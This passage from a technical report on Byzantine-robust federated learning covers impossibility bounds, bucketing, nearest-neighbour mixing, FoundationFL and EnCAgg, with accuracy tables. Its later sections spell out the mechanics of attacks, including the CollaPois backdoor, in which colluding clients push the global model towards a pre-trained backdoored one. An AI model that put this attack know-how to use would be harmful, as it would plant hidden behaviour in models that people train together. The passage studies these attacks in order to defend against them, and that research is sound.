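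Here $H$ is the set of honest clients, $L_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $L_H$ is the average honest loss. $G^2$ limits the disagreement that remains at the optimum, and $B^2$ limits how fast it grows elsewhere. The theorem assumes that $G$ is positive and that $L_H$ is smooth and has a curvature of at least μ > 0. A method can then guarantee a loss within ε of the minimum only if

$$\delta<\frac1{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varepsilon\ge\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-(2+B^2)\delta}$$

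The first condition gives the breakdown point, which is one half only when $B=0$. The last two columns of the table below show the second fraction in the formula for ε.

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Floor factor, 10% attackers | Floor factor, 20% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 10% | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The drift example at the start of the report had two clients, one with a loss nine times as steep as the other's. If honest clients were split equally between these two types, $B^2$ would have to exceed 0.64, so the breakdown point would be below 38%.

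The proof relies on honest clients that are almost indifferent to a parameter. Take ten clients, three of them Byzantine:

- Three clients have the loss ½(w − 10)², which is lowest at 10.
- Four have the almost flat loss 0.005w², which is lowest at 0.
- Three have the loss ½w², which is also lowest at 0.

The honest optimum is 30/3.04 = 9.9 if the last three clients are the attackers, and 0 if the first three are. The server can't tell the two cases apart, so any answer is off by at least 4.9 in one of them. If the middle four had the loss ½w², the optimum in the first case would be 4.3, and the unavoidable error would be only 2.1. Rare data can give a few clients a steep loss, and attackers can imitate it.

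An experiment by Allouah and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding data from one class, and attackers that reversed the sign of their gradients. Four well-known robust rules, each strengthened by the mixing step described below, all failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were attackers, which here means at least four attackers.

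A robust rule guarantees convergence to an error floor if κ$B^2$ < 1, although training may slow down. With the smallest possible κ, this guarantee would extend exactly to the breakdown point, but no known rule achieves this. With 5% attackers, the trimmed mean has a proved κ of 0.35, so its guarantee covers $B^2$ up to 2.8, while the impossibility result would allow up to 18. The analysis assumes that every client sends one exact gradient per round. Taking several local steps, as in FedAvg, would add client drift to the spread among honest clients' updates.

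### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Both methods average clients' updates with one another before an existing robust rule combines them. This makes the rule less likely to discard updates from clients with rare data.

Suppose five honest clients send 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6, which average 2.4, and an attacker sends −100. The median of all six values is 0, because the two honest clients with unusual data are in the minority.

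**Bucketing**, proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, works as follows:

1. The server shuffles the clients and puts them into buckets of $s$, here two.
2. It averages each bucket. One shuffle gives (0, 6), (0, 6) and (0, −100), with averages 3, 3 and −50.
3. It applies the robust rule to the averages. The median is 3, much closer to 2.4.

A less lucky shuffle gives the pairs (0, 0), (0, 6) and (6, −100). Their averages are 0, 3 and −47, so the median is 0 again, as it is in 60% of shuffles.

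**Nearest-neighbour mixing**, from *Fixing by Mixing*, involves no chance:

1. For each client, the server finds the $n-f$ updates closest to that client's own, which is included. Here that is five of the six.
2. It replaces the client's update with their average. Each honest client's five nearest values are the honest ones, so its update becomes 2.4. The attacker's becomes (−100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 6)/5 = −18.8.
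3. It applies the robust rule. The median of five 2.4s and one −18.8 is 2.4, the exact honest average.

An attacker who sends −5 is harder to stop. The clients at 0 are now closer to −5 than to 6, so mixing gives them an average of 0.2.

| Rule | Attacker sends −100 | Attacker sends −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −14.7 | 1.2 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Bucketing, then median | 0 (60%) or 3 (40%) | 0 (20%), 0.5 (40%) or 3 (40%) |
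| Mixing, then median | 2.4 | 0.2 |

Bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by $s$, but it can also multiply the Byzantine share by $s$. In the example, one attacker among six clients becomes one bad bucket among three. The theoretical guarantee therefore covers Krum with buckets of two only when fewer than an eighth of clients are attackers, and it holds only on average over shuffles. The extra computation is negligible.

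In the mimic test, where a fifth of clients were attackers, buckets of two still raised accuracy from 37.3% to 53.2% for Krum, from 64.3% to 78.6% for the median and from 78.9% to 91.2% for the geometric median. Plain averaging remained the most accurate, at 92.7%.

Mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

Its guarantee holds for every set of updates, without any averaging over shuffles. The server has to compare every pair of clients, as it does for Krum, and it needs a value for $f$. The formula gives these upper limits on κ:

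| Rule | 1% attackers | 5% attackers | 20% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.35 | 2.7 |
| Median | 4.1 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Mixing, then median | 0.41 | 2.3 | 16 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Mixing improves the median's proven guarantee only when fewer than about 9% of clients are attackers, but in practice it also helps when the share is much higher. Allouah and colleagues ran tests on MNIST at α = 0.1 with 17 clients, four of them attackers. Each entry below is the percentage accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks.

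| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Plain averaging reached 98.0% without attackers, so even the best combination fell 19 points short of that on an easy dataset. The figures are each method's highest accuracy at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate the accuracy of its final model.

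### FoundationFL and the case against new rules

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, answer their title's question with no. Their method, FoundationFL, keeps the trimmed mean or median and adds artificial updates to the ones it combines. In each round, the server:

1. finds the largest and smallest value that any client sent for each parameter, which gives two extreme vectors;
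2. measures each client's distance to the nearer of the two;
3. picks the client for which this distance is greatest, and adds copies of its update, by default half as many as there are clients;
4. applies the trimmed mean or median to the enlarged set.

The table shows test error, in per cent, when 20% of clients send updates designed to push the trimmed mean and median off course.

| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | FoundationFL with trimmed mean |
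|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 32 | 27 | 5 |
| MNIST, four classes per client | 6 | 13 | 42 | 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18 | 38 | 47 | 19 |
| Purchase | 17 | 60 | 47 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22 | 83 | 79 | 25 |

On MNIST, the error stayed at or below 12% when up to 45% of clients were attackers. When half were attackers, one attack raised the error to 64% with the trimmed mean and 27% with the median.

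These results are strong, but the theory behind them is weak. The theorems assume that losses are strongly convex and that the server computes artificial updates from its own clean data, but FoundationFL's server has no such data. The error they allow shrinks towards zero as datasets grow and contains no term for differences between clients. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound that rules out such shrinking error for non-IID data when the server has nothing trustworthy to compare updates with.

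The copying step also gives one client a lot of influence. With 100 clients, 20 of them attackers, the server adds 50 copies of one client's update, then trims the 20 highest and 20 lowest values for each parameter. Up to 51 of the remaining 110 values can come from that client. When Fang and colleagues used the selected update alone, the error rose to 91% under two attacks, which suggests that the server sometimes selects an attacker.

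An attacker who knows the method could aim for that. Under the threat model, the attacker knows every client's update and the aggregation rule but not the artificial updates, even though anyone who knows the clients' updates can calculate the artificial ones. The two attacks the paper calls adaptive come from a 2019 study, so they do not target the selection step.

*EnCAgg*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), instead proposes a new rule designed to keep gradients from honest clients with unusual data. The server reduces all gradients to the two dimensions in which they vary most, groups those that lie close together, and uses a few clients known to be honest to identify the honest group. A small generator network then produces artificial points along the edge of that group. When the server groups the gradients again, these points can connect the unusual honest gradients to the rest of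 the honest group. The server averages only the real gradients in the final group.

EnCAgg needs at least two clients that are certain to be honest, much as the robust methods related to SCAFFOLD need trusted data. Its threat model also assumes that attackers don't know the aggregation rule. An attacker who knew the rule could place its updates just outside the honest group, where the bridge might include them, or hide a change in dimensions that the server leaves out.

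### Attacks that exploit scattered updates

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents CollaPois, a backdoor attack that relies on differences between honest clients. The attacker trains one backdoored model $X$ in advance and gives it to all the clients it controls. Each of them sends the difference between $X$ and the current global model, multiplied by a random factor just below 1. These malicious updates add up because they all point towards $X$, while honest updates point in many directions and partly cancel out.

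The paper derives how many malicious clients are enough to move the global model towards $X$ in one round. With random factors between 0.9 and 1, the formula gives 32% of clients if honest updates are 60° from the direction opposite the attack. At 80° it gives under 3%, because honest updates then barely oppose the attack.

The experiments support the claim that skew helps this attacker, but the measured effect is much smaller, only a few percentage points. With 1% of clients compromised, the attack succeeded on average 83.3% of the time at α = 0.01 and 79.9% at α = 100. Under one personalised method, success rose slightly as clients' data became more alike.

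Differences between clients were larger. On FEMNIST, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on the most affected 1% of clients, whose data most resembled the attacker's, and 32% of the time on the least affected half. Part of this gap comes from the measurement, because the paper ranks clients partly by attack success. Its formula for attack success also counts inputs that already belong to the target class, which inflates the result for clients that hold mostly that class.

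Among the defences, Krum lowered ordinary accuracy by 25% on average, and the robust learning rate, the sign-based rule that made honest models inaccurate in *BackFed*'s tests, lowered it by 62%. Norm clipping with added noise preserved more accuracy, but attack success still reached 92% in some settings.

### Why a small gradient error can hide a backdoor

Like the earlier theorem on flipped labels, the theorems for bucketing and mixing measure error only on honest data, so they don't cover backdoors. Suppose a model has a parameter $w$ that matters for ordinary inputs and a parameter $v$ that matters only when a trigger is present. The honest loss is ½w², which doesn't depend on $v$. If honest updates to $v$ scatter slightly around zero, a robust rule may let an attacker shift $v$ by 0.01 per round, or by 10 over 1,000 rounds. The honest data doesn't correct this shift, and the honest loss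 and its gradient are still zero at $w = 0$.

This example can't occur if the honest loss is $\mu$-strongly convex, because the loss then has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction. A model whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum lies within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\mu}$ of the best parameters, which limits how far an attacker can move $v$. Neural network losses aren't strongly convex, so this bound doesn't apply to them.

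Karimireddy and colleagues say they study overall accuracy, not backdoors. A rule can largely preserve accuracy and still fail to stop a backdoor. In CIFAR-10 tests by Fang and colleagues, a distributed backdoor attack raised the trimmed mean's error by only three percentage points, to 28%, but the backdoor succeeded 96% of the time. FoundationFL cut the backdoor's success rate to 1%, though none of its theorems guarantees this.
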